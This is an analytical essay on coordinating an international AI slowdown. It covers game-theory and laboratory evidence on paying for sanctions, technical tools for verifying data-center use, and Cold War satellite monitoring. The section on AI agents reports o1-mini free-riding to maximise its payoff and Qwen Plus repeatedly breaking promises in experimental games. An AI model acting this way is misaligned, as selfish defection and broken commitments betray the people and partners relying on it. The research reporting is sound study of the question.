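The chance of getting an institution falls when it needs more members. If the inspectorate cost 3.5, four companies would have to attend, and the chance of getting it would fall to about 4%, although it would still be worth 2.5 more to the group than it cost. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, reports Dixit and Olson's result that the chance of an efficient outcome in the mixed equilibrium also falls as the number of parties grows. With the original cost of 1.5 and a very large number of companies, the chance of getting the inspectorate would be about 19%.

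In better equilibria, exactly two companies attend and the inspectorate is certain to exist. Neither wants to leave, because it would lose its 0.25, and none of the other four wants to join, because its payoff would drop from 1 to 0.5. But there are 15 possible pairs, and every company would rather be one of the four that stay away. Choosing which two will attend is itself a coordination problem, so these equilibria help only companies that have already solved it. In another equilibrium nobody attends, because a company that came alone would achieve nothing.

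Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient equilibrium in their model disappears with even very small transaction costs. The example of the six companies is almost as sensitive to these costs. If attending cost each company 0.05 in travel and staff time, the only symmetric equilibrium would be for all six to stay home, although two companies would still attend if they had somehow been singled out.

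### When staying away doesn't pay

Defenders of Coase have replied that a good from which nobody can be excluded violates his condition of clear property rights, and that it is unclear why the players can't coordinate on one of the efficient equilibria. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) answered both objections with a case in which people can be excluded from the good and every equilibrium in which the parties settle on definite choices is inefficient.

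Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the gains, each family ends up with 8. If family A refuses to contribute, family B can buy a cable alone and charge A for access. If they split the value of that access equally, B does best by buying the poor cable, which leaves B with 5 and A with 10. Each family would therefore prefer that the other buy the cable, and if both hold out, they get nothing. AI companies could face the same problem with a shared testing laboratory, even one that served only paying members.

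Ellingsen and Paltseva assume, following Dixit and Olson, that a party that stays away can't make its own offer, and they admit that this is debatable. Other models let the parties negotiate again. In *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022), everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium of the kind the paper considers, unless the talks break off first. That is encouraging for rivals with plenty of time, but less so for those who expect a decisive breakthrough within a few years.

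A more important limit is that a party gains by staying away only if the others can manage without it. Ellingsen and Paltseva contrast their families with a standard example, a beekeeper and the owner of an apple orchard. The bees and the trees need each other, so neither owner gains by avoiding negotiations. The same is true in the inspectorate example if there are only two companies. Both would have to attend, so a company that stayed away would get nothing, and one that attended would lose nothing if the other didn't come.

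Neither the United States nor China can get mutual inspection by letting the other accept inspectors on its behalf. If they fail to agree, the likely reasons are fear of what inspection would reveal, disagreement over terms, or a belief that they would gain more by racing, and Dixit and Olson's argument about free riding adds little. The argument applies better to smaller AI companies and to countries with a few large data centers, which can hope to benefit from a slowdown that others arrange and enforce. If the deal took effect only once enough parties joined, it would need more of these companies and countries to take part.

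*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment with the same two stages, in which subjects decided whether to take part and those who did then bargained. The groups fell short of full efficiency but did somewhat better than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly with more players. Letting the subjects talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate on the efficient outcome.

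### People who chose to pay for sanctions

In an experiment published in 1986, the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would pay for a sanctioning system. Japanese subjects in groups of four repeatedly received small sums of money and decided how much to give the others, who shared double the amount. In some groups, they could also pay into a fund that fined whoever had given the least. When there was no fund, subjects who had scored low on a trust questionnaire gave less than trusting subjects, but when there was one, they paid more into it.

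The people with the least trust were the most willing to pay for a checking institution, which is a problem for critics who think that such an institution needs trust to get started. When Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four North Americans, the main findings held. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more without sanctions. He had also expected the two nationalities to pay different amounts for sanctions, but they did not.

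In "The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions" (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had subjects choose between a group with sanctions and one without in each of 30 rounds. Subjects then decided how much of 20 tokens to put into their group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, a member could then spend a token to take three away from another member or give another member one.

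Only about a third of the subjects chose the group with sanctions at first, but 92.9% were in it by the end, according to the summary in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Members of that group contributed an average of 18.3 of their 20 tokens, while contributions in the other group fell toward zero. Enough people paid to punish free riders to make the sanctioning group more profitable, although a theorist who expected selfish players would have predicted no punishment and equally poor results in both groups. Others then joined for the higher earnings, so nobody had to persuade the whole population in advance. But people outside the sanctioning group received nothing from its pool, whereas a developer that stayed out of a slowdown would share in the extra safety and might also take the market.

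Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl examined this harder case in "Institution Formation in Public Goods Games" (2009). Players in groups of four first said whether they would join an organization that would fine any member who failed to contribute in full to a common pool. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and the organization formed only if all of them voted for it. Members shared its cost, while outsiders could contribute nothing and still receive their share of the pool. In theory, some players should stay out and let the others fund both the organization and the pool.

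Groups did form organizations, which raised cooperation, but most included all four players. Volunteers often voted down a smaller organization that would have left them better off, apparently because they refused to let an outsider profit from their efforts. Among AI companies, the same refusal could put pressure on the last holdout, who can't count on the others to go ahead. It could also stop several willing companies from making a worthwhile agreement while one important rival stays out.

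The terms of membership also affect whether people join. In laboratory tests reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), few players joined a coalition when its rules demanded full cooperation from members, as the theory had predicted. The decision to join raises a version of the problem that Downs and his co-authors found in treaties, where the agreements that would change behavior most are also the ones that parties have the most reason to avoid.

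### AI agents choosing institutions

AI agents may someday negotiate for companies and governments, so the institutions they choose are of some interest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the 2006 experiment for language models. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds under nearly the same rules. They could not talk to one another and were not told what to aim for. Some of the models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

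| Players | Chose sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 92.9% at the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The figures for the models are averages over all the rounds. Llama behaved most like people, but it relied on rewards and hardly ever punished anyone. OpenAI's o1-mini usually avoided sanctions and free-rode 69% of the time. Its stated reason in one round was that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff. Joining the group with sanctions didn't guarantee cooperation either. The medium version of o3-mini always joined that group but consistently contributed only about half its tokens.

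Newer models gave a different result when the institution took fewer resources to run. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. With no institution, nearly all the recent models defected nearly all the time. The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, the agents proposed contracts that moved points between players based on each player's actions, and voted on which to use. In another, the agents proposed and chose a mediator that would act for any player who delegated to it.

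On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without help, 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. They scored only 0.23 to 0.32 with reputation, where partners changed but could see part of one another's record. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, the scores for repetition, mediation and contracts rose almost to 1. The models mostly gave selfish reasons for cooperating.

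This is the best evidence among the AI experiments that self-interest can be enough for adoption. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that, under each of these remedies, rational players can reach an outcome they all prefer to mutual defection, provided repeated play is likely enough to continue. But they note that another equilibrium remains, in which everyone rejects the contract and defects. The agents usually avoided it, perhaps because accepting a contract required so little of them. No agent had to give up anything to write or enforce a contract, so the test left out most of the second-order problem.

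AI agents have been less willing to give one another the job of punishing. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, had six copies of one model write their own rules by majority vote in a grid world, a trading market and a public goods game in which players could pay to punish. In 30 runs, no agent proposed a rule telling players to pay to punish free riders. Agents did propose a 5% penalty for low contributions, so they were not opposed to all sanctions, but their rules depended on voluntary compliance.

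The researchers' separate automated search for good rules did arrive at costly punishment. Its rules scored 0.472 in the public goods game on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, against 0.376 for the rules the agents wrote themselves. But when the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, the imposed rules still required agents to contribute everything. In that game, these rules did worse than having no rules.

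Some models cooperate much more once somebody else has set up an enforcer. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put groups of five agents under a manager who could reward or punish them. Without communication or a manager, xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases, and with a manager it always did. Alibaba's Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but kept breaking its promises. The agents could not choose to go without a manager, although in some versions they elected one, and single-model groups never voted a manager out in 27 elections. Communication also helped, although it had not helped the human subjects in the 2016 experiment. Without a manager, public messages raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%, though this measure counts any contribution above zero as cooperation.

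These results are little evidence of how people would behave. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public goods game raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The agents' decisions to punish were almost unrelated to whether they had been punished in the previous round. Newer models may well behave differently, since every model in these studies is at least a generation old and the studies' results already conflict.

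### What rivals lack

The human experiments refute the strict form of the objection. People will pay for sanctions, distrustful people will pay more, and a population that at first avoids a sanctioning institution can end up joining it. Supporters of coordination technology can fairly say that the regress stops in practice far more often than the theory allows. But the subjects had several kinds of help that rival states, and to a lesser extent rival companies, would lack.

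A subject in the 2006 experiment who tried the sanctioning group and disliked it could switch back in the next round, having lost only a few tokens. In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) found that voluntary participation raised cooperation because players could threaten to leave free riders, while being able to choose partners had little effect. Countries can also leave a treaty, but they then return to the race, where a rival's AI still affects them. Inspectors will also still know what they saw inside data centers after the agreement ends.

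Repetition also helped. Most subjects in the 2006 experiment chose wrongly at first and had 29 more rounds to learn from the mistake. Ostrom's farmers learned by trial and error over much longer periods, and some of their early dams washed out in the first heavy rains. An AI slowdown might allow this kind of learning if it began with small demands and the technology advanced gradually, but not if a single undetected violation could decide the race.

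The experimenter also enforced the rules. When one subject paid to fine another, the experimenter deducted the fine, and the person fined could not appeal, refuse to pay or retaliate outside the game. AI companies in the same country can rely on courts for similar enforcement, but no court can collect a fine from the United States or China against its will. The companies should therefore find the second-order problem easier than governments do, if antitrust law lets them make the agreement.

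Finally, the experimenters' software reported contributions accurately and the subjects had no reason to doubt it, so they were deciding whether to pay for punishment when checking was already free and reliable. If AI verification could be as free and reliable, their willingness to pay would be a good sign for an agreement. But someone would first have to get the equipment into a rival's data center and persuade both sides to trust its readings, which no subject in these experiments had to do.

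## What AI verification tools require from each side

A government that wants to know how a rival uses AI chips can observe from a distance, rely on features built into the chips, install devices in the rival's data centers, or ask the operator for a mathematical proof. Remote observation doesn't require the rival's consent, but it reveals little about what the chips are doing. The other methods reveal more, but each requires the rival to agree to something first.

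### Four kinds of tool

"National technical means" is the arms control term for satellites and other tools that a state uses to monitor a rival from outside its territory. A state can use the resulting images and intercepted signals to estimate the location and size of large data centers. But a satellite can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rather track chips from the factory onward than rely on remote observation, even for finding secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

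Some AI chips, including NVIDIA's H100, already contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose code and data even the chip's owner can't read or alter. A developer runs its work inside, and the chip produces a signed statement about what ran. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such a statement could show that a training run stayed under a limit on computing power, or left out a prohibited dataset, without revealing the model. The chipmaker builds the feature, and the buyer installs it by using the chip. Both sides have to trust the chipmaker, which is hard for China when the chipmaker is American.

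*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the feature needs more research before governments can depend on it for AI chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) is more optimistic about checking finished models as they run and suggests that companies could comply if a regulator gave them two or three years. At the time, Google and Amazon did not offer the feature in their main services for running models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented any use of it for that purpose.

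A related design puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), this processor issues "receipts" showing what data the chip processed and how. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but there has been little visible progress since.

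Devices installed in a data center measure the traffic, memory or power use of existing machines and send an alarm or a short record. Many firms could build them. As with Amodo's taps, installing them requires the consent of the operator and its government, who must also keep admitting inspectors to check for tampering.

The operator runs special software on its private records to produce a mathematical proof, which the verifier can check on its own computer. Both sides can trust the mathematics without trusting each other. But a valid proof about ten jobs doesn't rule out an eleventh that the operator never recorded, so the verifier still needs a way to know that the records are complete.

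| Kind of tool | Who builds it | Who installs it | Who must trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | The verifier | The verifier | The verifier, and any allies it wants to persuade |
| Features built into chips | The chipmaker | The prover, by using the chips | Both sides must trust the chipmaker |
| Devices in a data center | Either side or an outside firm | The prover, or inspectors it admits | The prover must trust that nothing leaks, the verifier that nothing is missing |
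| Proofs from the operator | Anyone who can write the software | The prover | Both must trust the mathematics, and the verifier must trust that the records are complete |

With all of them, governments still have to decide what to do about a bad result.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, any one of which could verify compliance alone if states fully developed it. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that compare a data center's power use with the work it declares. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs could start soonest because they need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues, who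 interviewed 18 experts, expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers are designed for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so they would not catch a small laboratory.

### Limiting the data that leaves a rack

Training a large model creates much more traffic between racks (cabinets of servers) than answering customers with a finished one. When many racks train a model together, each works on different data and then shares its corrections to the model's weights, called gradients, with the others. A rack that only answers customers mostly receives and sends text. A cap on traffic between racks can therefore obstruct training while customers barely notice.

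*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in network traffic between training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, and using it to answer customers. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients takes up 1.34 terabytes. A group of chips has to send that much and receive that much at every training step, so if a step takes ten seconds, the traffic averages about 270 gigabytes per second. If a group of 72 chips answers customers instead, and each chip generates 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second at two bytes per token, the group sends out 1.4 megabytes per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

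They also tried the idea on two connected machines with four NVIDIA chips between them. In one comparison, training sent about a gigabyte per second between the machines, while answering requests sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second. The training runs could not have finished in a reasonable time under that limit.

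In one protocol, the verifier proposes a limit and supplies monitoring software. The prover installs the software and reports its readings, and the verifier checks that they stay below the limit. In the weakest version, the verifier trusts the prover's claim that the readings are accurate and cover every connection. A stronger version uses secure chips to authenticate the readings, which requires trust in the chips' maker.

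In the test, loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so the rules would need an exception for it. The software took a reading only every 15 seconds, and the test used just four chips, far fewer than a data center with a hundred thousand. The biggest uncertainty is how far researchers will reduce the traffic that training needs. The limit still worked against the low-traffic training method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, but there is little published evidence about such methods at the scale of the largest models.

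Plan A would go further and physically remove the high-speed network that connects racks for training. The slower network that carries customers' requests would remain but would need a bandwidth limit. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one set of gradients for a trillion-weight model, even at one byte per weight, while ordinary training needs that exchange every few seconds.

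The AI Futures Project optimistically estimates that as little as 0.1% of the world's AI computing power might escape monitoring. If so, the limits on monitored data centers need not slow training by more than roughly a thousand times. At that point, the hidden chips could do as much training as all the monitored ones, and tightening the limits further would achieve little.

The vendor Lucid Computing describes its own design in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The design adds a router that randomly assigns customers' requests to groups of chips, which makes it harder for the groups to train a model together. Nobody has to read the traffic or rerun any work, so the prover reveals less than it would to a network tap.

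### Wiping memory

Data can still accumulate inside a rack when its outgoing traffic is limited. Periodic memory wipes are meant to clear that data. The verifier has the rack fill its memory with random data, then requests pieces of it from unpredictable locations. The rack can return them correctly and on time only if the random data has replaced whatever was there before. The operator then loads an approved model and resumes serving customers.

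Amodo's first test suggests that wiping a full rack takes about 24 hours and might still miss more than 100 terabytes of storage, because drives contain spare capacity that the rest of the machine can't normally reach. Both figures are preliminary, and the second appears to be scaled up from a figure for individual drives. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the drives take longest. It estimates that wiping a whole pod, a self-contained group of perhaps a few hundred chips, takes tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the drives.

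Engineers could keep the drives outside the racks. But even a half-hour wipe would take up 2% of a data center's working time if done daily, and 25% if done every two hours. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that only very frequent wipes, or equally strict versions of other checks, would give real confidence that training had slowed much. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of those standards.

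### Taps and recomputation

Limits and wipes restrict what a data center can do, while network taps produce evidence of what it did. This evidence consists of hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. Anyone who has the data can calculate the same hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the data, and even a slight change to the data gives a different hash.

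Cankaya's design works as follows:

1. Taps copy all the traffic entering and leaving a pod and calculate hashes of it.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the traffic itself, with a record of what each part was.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover sends the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared work and compare the results with the original output.
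6. A short verdict leaves the room, and the data stays inside.

Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use ordinary taps, so the basic equipment exists. Taps on a pod's outside connections are the easier kind, because they mostly handle text and files. Monitoring a training run could require taps on much busier connections inside the data center. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unresolved questions about these busier connections, including whether the light signals would need amplifying after a tap splits them. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration that covers only finished models.

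Recomputation works best when an honest rerun gives exactly the same answer. AI chips round off numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the last digits, so two honest runs can differ slightly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that trained models give identical results if the verifier knows certain details of the hardware and software. Only one of those details, the number of requests that the chips process together, changes during normal operation, so the operator has little extra to record. Training can also be repeated exactly, and the AI company Thinking Machines has reported that this reduces performance by about 5%.

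A match shows that the operator described its work correctly, but not that the agreement allowed the work. Someone still has to look at the program and decide whether it was training a model. Plan A would make this easier with a list of approved models and approved code for running them, so the verifier would only have to check whether a program is on the list.

### A sampling example

Rerunning everything would take as much computing power as the original work, but the verifier can learn a great deal from a small sample. Suppose a data center declares 10 million jobs in a month and 1% of the declarations are false. If the verifier picks one at random, there is a 99% chance that it is honest. If it picks n, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is

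1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 300 checks, this is about 0.95, even though the verifier has rerun only three jobs in every 100,000. The total number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula, so a data center ten times as busy would need the same number of checks.

| Jobs checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
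| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

In the earlier example of two developers, an 11% chance of detection per period was enough to deter cheating, and twelve checks per period would provide it. When the payoff from cheating rose from 5 to 15, the required chance of detection rose to 67%, for which 110 checks per period would be enough.

Cheating on a smaller scale is harder to detect, but it also achieves less. If all the jobs are about the same size, a developer that lies about 0.1% of them in a data center with 100,000 chips gains the use of about 100 chips. An agreement would have to limit the size of each job, because otherwise one false declaration could cover an entire training run.

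The formula assumes that rerunning a falsely declared job always exposes it. It also applies only to declared work in monitored data centers, so sampling more jobs will not reveal an undeclared data center.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here the statement might be that a particular model produced the recorded answer to a particular request. The prover first gives the verifier a hash of the model's weights, so that the prover can't switch models later. When the verifier challenges a record, the prover's computers generate a proof and the verifier checks it. The weights stay secret, although most current systems reveal the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers.

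The drawback is that generating the proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation in informal tests on very small models. Proving only a sample of the tokens makes this less prohibitive. If a data center generates 10 trillion tokens a day and sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, then at a millionfold overhead it can prove one token in a billion, or 10,000 a day. That is enough to catch a 0.1% rate of cheating almost every time. Specialists have objected that each proof may also have to cover all the text before the token, which could multiply the computation by another 10,000. Others think a better choice of what to prove would avoid this.

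Larger models have given better results. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The chip could normally run that pass in under a second, so proving it took a few thousand times as long. zkLLM probably did better than the informal tests partly because it works with whole numbers, which suit these proofs, while those tests reproduced the chip's own arithmetic exactly.

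At zkLLM's speed, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. Cankaya calculates that the same assurance for a model a hundred times larger would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. This assumes that the computation needed keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* reports that earlier systems of this kind handle models of only up to about 13 billion weights.

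*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports proofs that are several orders of magnitude faster to produce. The method's security depends partly on statistical properties of neural networks, so a verifier would want to confirm that those properties hold for the model in question.

These figures are all for running finished models. For training, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that a usable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would slow training by less than 10%. The paper lists 13 unsolved problems, and its design also depends on observing the network between machines. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that reruns sampled parts of a smaller kind of training on trusted hardware, and puts the slowdown at 11 to 36%.

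These timelines may be too long. Reducing the computation the proofs require is a mathematical problem with a clear measure of success, which suits automated research. Cankaya has already called the working draft outdated because zero-knowledge proofs could become practical sooner than it estimated.

### Who makes the checking hardware

The computers that rerun a job have to handle the prover's secrets in readable form. Computers made by the verifier may leak those secrets, while computers made by the prover may report a match when there was none. A neutral supplier would solve the problem only if each government believed the other had not interfered with the supplier's chips. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

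A partial answer is to let the verifier build the machine and restrict what can leave the room. At a thousand bits per second, copying out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But a page of text would take less than half a minute, and might be enough to describe a valuable training method or expose a customer's private messages. Cankaya therefore wants almost no leakage from the room where recomputation takes place.

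Cankaya's main proposal does not need a chip that both sides trust. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would receive the same data and rerun the same job. A verdict would leave the room only if their results matched, and a mismatch would trigger an investigation. The prover would also get a copy of everything the verifier's devices sent out, and could check it against its own calculation to make sure they had added nothing. Both sides would have to inspect only simple parts with no electronics to tamper with, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibers.

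The verifier's own trusted computer could be quite small. It could send the heavy calculation to ordinary, untrusted AI chips, as long as it sent only the inputs and withheld the prover's claimed answer so that the chips couldn't simply repeat it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to taps, with processors from each side checking the other's hashes. It doesn't propose a way to do the physical monitoring needed to rule out secret communication devices. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a procedure for settling disagreements between two servers when at least one of them is honest. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, so even very large models would need few steps. Each government could be confident that one server was honest if it had supplied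 that server, but it would still have to convince the other government.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) suggest a different solution in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They call a data center's work compartmentalized if it divides into separate pieces that each need little input and computing power and produce little output. Answering customers' requests divides this way. Even a request a million tokens long needs only about 2 megabytes of input, apart from a fixed copy of the model that every request shares. Training doesn't divide this way, because each step continues from the one before. For one of the largest open models, the data carried from step to step would be 10 to 20 terabytes, millions of times more than the long request's input.

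If this distinction holds, the prover could do the recomputation on its own hardware without showing the verifier the program or the data. The verifier would only need to use the hashes to confirm that every piece was small enough and reproduced the recorded traffic. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center could not pass their tests during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed for the purpose. Other researchers have only begun to examine that argument. The verifier would also still need hashes it could trust, which leaves open the question of who makes the taps.

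Baker and colleagues acknowledge that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Cankaya's design also assumes guards, cameras and sensors around the machines, and inspectors who take parts away for examination. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how they would investigate a failed check, with the prover disclosing more at each stage until they find the cause. The design leaves the details of that process open because they are partly political. Rivals could therefore do without a shared trusted chip, but they would still have to agree on who guards the building, what the inspectors may see and how an investigation ends.

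### Physical access instead of new technology

Scher and Thiergart found that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. To locate a country's AI chips remotely, for example, governments would probably need new or modified chips that report their position and resist tampering, but inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and setting up cameras. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but Scher and Thiergart still thought verification was probably feasible at short notice if governments wanted it enough.

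Others have made similar or stronger claims since. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that governments can verify, now or soon, the amount and location of computing power and how much of it goes to training. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside a laboratory's staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. It concludes that a slowdown is already technically possible and that the only uncertainty is whether the US and Chinese governments want one.

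If access can replace tools, political will is scarcer than technology, at least for a first agreement. It appears to be very scarce. According to Friedman, Plan A has a 3 to 15% chance of happening by its authors' individual estimates, and their analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Scher and Thiergart don't dispute the shortage. They assumed substantial political will from the start, so they show what governments could do with it but not how likely governments are to have it.

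Using inspectors in place of devices makes the political problem harder, because an inspector who walks through a data center and questions its engineers learns far more than a verifier who receives only hashes. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the governments most worried about their secrets would be the least willing to accept this. Better tools would therefore help even if political will is the main thing lacking, because an agreement would require less of it. Some would still be needed, since taps and wipes also require inspectors to check the installation.

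A limit on traffic between racks may be the best compromise available now. Engineers can enforce it with ordinary equipment, and the verifier can see how much data moves without seeing its contents. A government that rejected even that would probably not change its mind because zero-knowledge proofs came to need less computation.

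## What one party can do alone: monitoring rivals and opening up

A government whose rival refuses inspectors, taps and traffic limits still has two options. It can watch the rival from outside, or it can open its own laboratories and hope the rival does the same. Both are forms of unilateral adoption, in which one party uses a tool without the consent or reciprocation of others. The superpowers tried both during the Cold War, and AI companies have recently tried opening up.

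### Spy satellites before treaties

The United States built its first spy satellites to find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had. President Eisenhower approved the program, Corona, in 1958. In August 1960 an Air Force plane caught the first capsule of film as it parachuted down. That single mission had photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, far fewer than American politicians had feared.

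The Pentagon began the Vela satellite program in 1959 to detect nuclear explosions in space, and later Vela satellites also watched the atmosphere. The first pair went up in October 1963, about a week after a treaty took effect that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has no verification provisions, so each side relied on what it could detect by itself.

Soviet diplomats wanted to outlaw spying from space but dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each side promised in both agreements not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or impede them by deliberate concealment. These promises did not require either country to change its existing construction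 practices.

The satellites therefore came more than a decade before the agreement to protect them. The agreement was also easy to reach, because both countries already had satellites and neither was about to give them up. This is good evidence that coordination technology does not always need prior coordination.

But the satellites also limited what the superpowers could agree on. The interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count in satellite photographs. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which the photographs didn't show, and both sides went on to add thousands.

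A state can deploy its own sensors without anyone's permission, but it may still be unsure what they detected. On 22 September 1979, a US Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual mark of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel of scientists concluded that the flash probably did not come from a nuclear test, but many US intelligence analysts thought it did. Historians still argue about it.

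### What outsiders can learn about a data center

Large AI data centers are easier to find than missiles because each one uses as much electricity as a city and releases nearly all of it as heat. Epoch AI, a research institute, opened a public database of the largest sites in November 2025. Its analysts combine satellite pictures with building permits and company statements. They count the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the chips could use. At its launch, the database covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing power, all of it at American sites.

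Electrical power is only a rough guide to computing power. A site whose cooling equipment can handle one gigawatt has room for 500,000 chips if each chip, with its share of networking and cooling, uses 2 kilowatts, or about 700,000 if each uses 1.4 kilowatts. The type of chip matters even more. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system needed more than twice as much electricity per calculation as NVIDIA's. An analyst who doesn't know which chips a Chinese site contains could therefore be wrong about its computing power by a factor of two.

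Thermal images can also contradict official accounts. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published thermal images of the gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, taken from an aircraft. Local officials had said that 15 of the 35 turbines were running, but the images showed at least 33 giving off heat. The flight was legal and fairly cheap in Tennessee, but it would be hard for anyone to repeat over Inner Mongolia. Satellites with thermal cameras could take coarser images there.

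In July 2025 Bloomberg News reporters found that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 NVIDIA chips in data centers in China's western deserts. American law barred the companies from buying these chips. Satellite pictures could confirm the construction, but not whether the companies had obtained the chips.

Electricity data might help to distinguish training from serving customers, which pictures can't do. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls sharply. "Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters" (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes these swings as a danger to the grid and proposes smoothing them with batteries, chip features and filler computation. Operators who adopt these methods to protect the grid will also erase the clearest outside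 sign of training, even if they aren't trying to hide it.

Remote monitoring can therefore support an agreement about the size and location of data centers, but probably not one about how companies use them. In an AI version of the 1972 promise, both sides might agree not to bury large sites or disguise their cooling equipment. This would require little change from either side, because commercial operators have no reason to do those things now.

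### How much trust the first step needs

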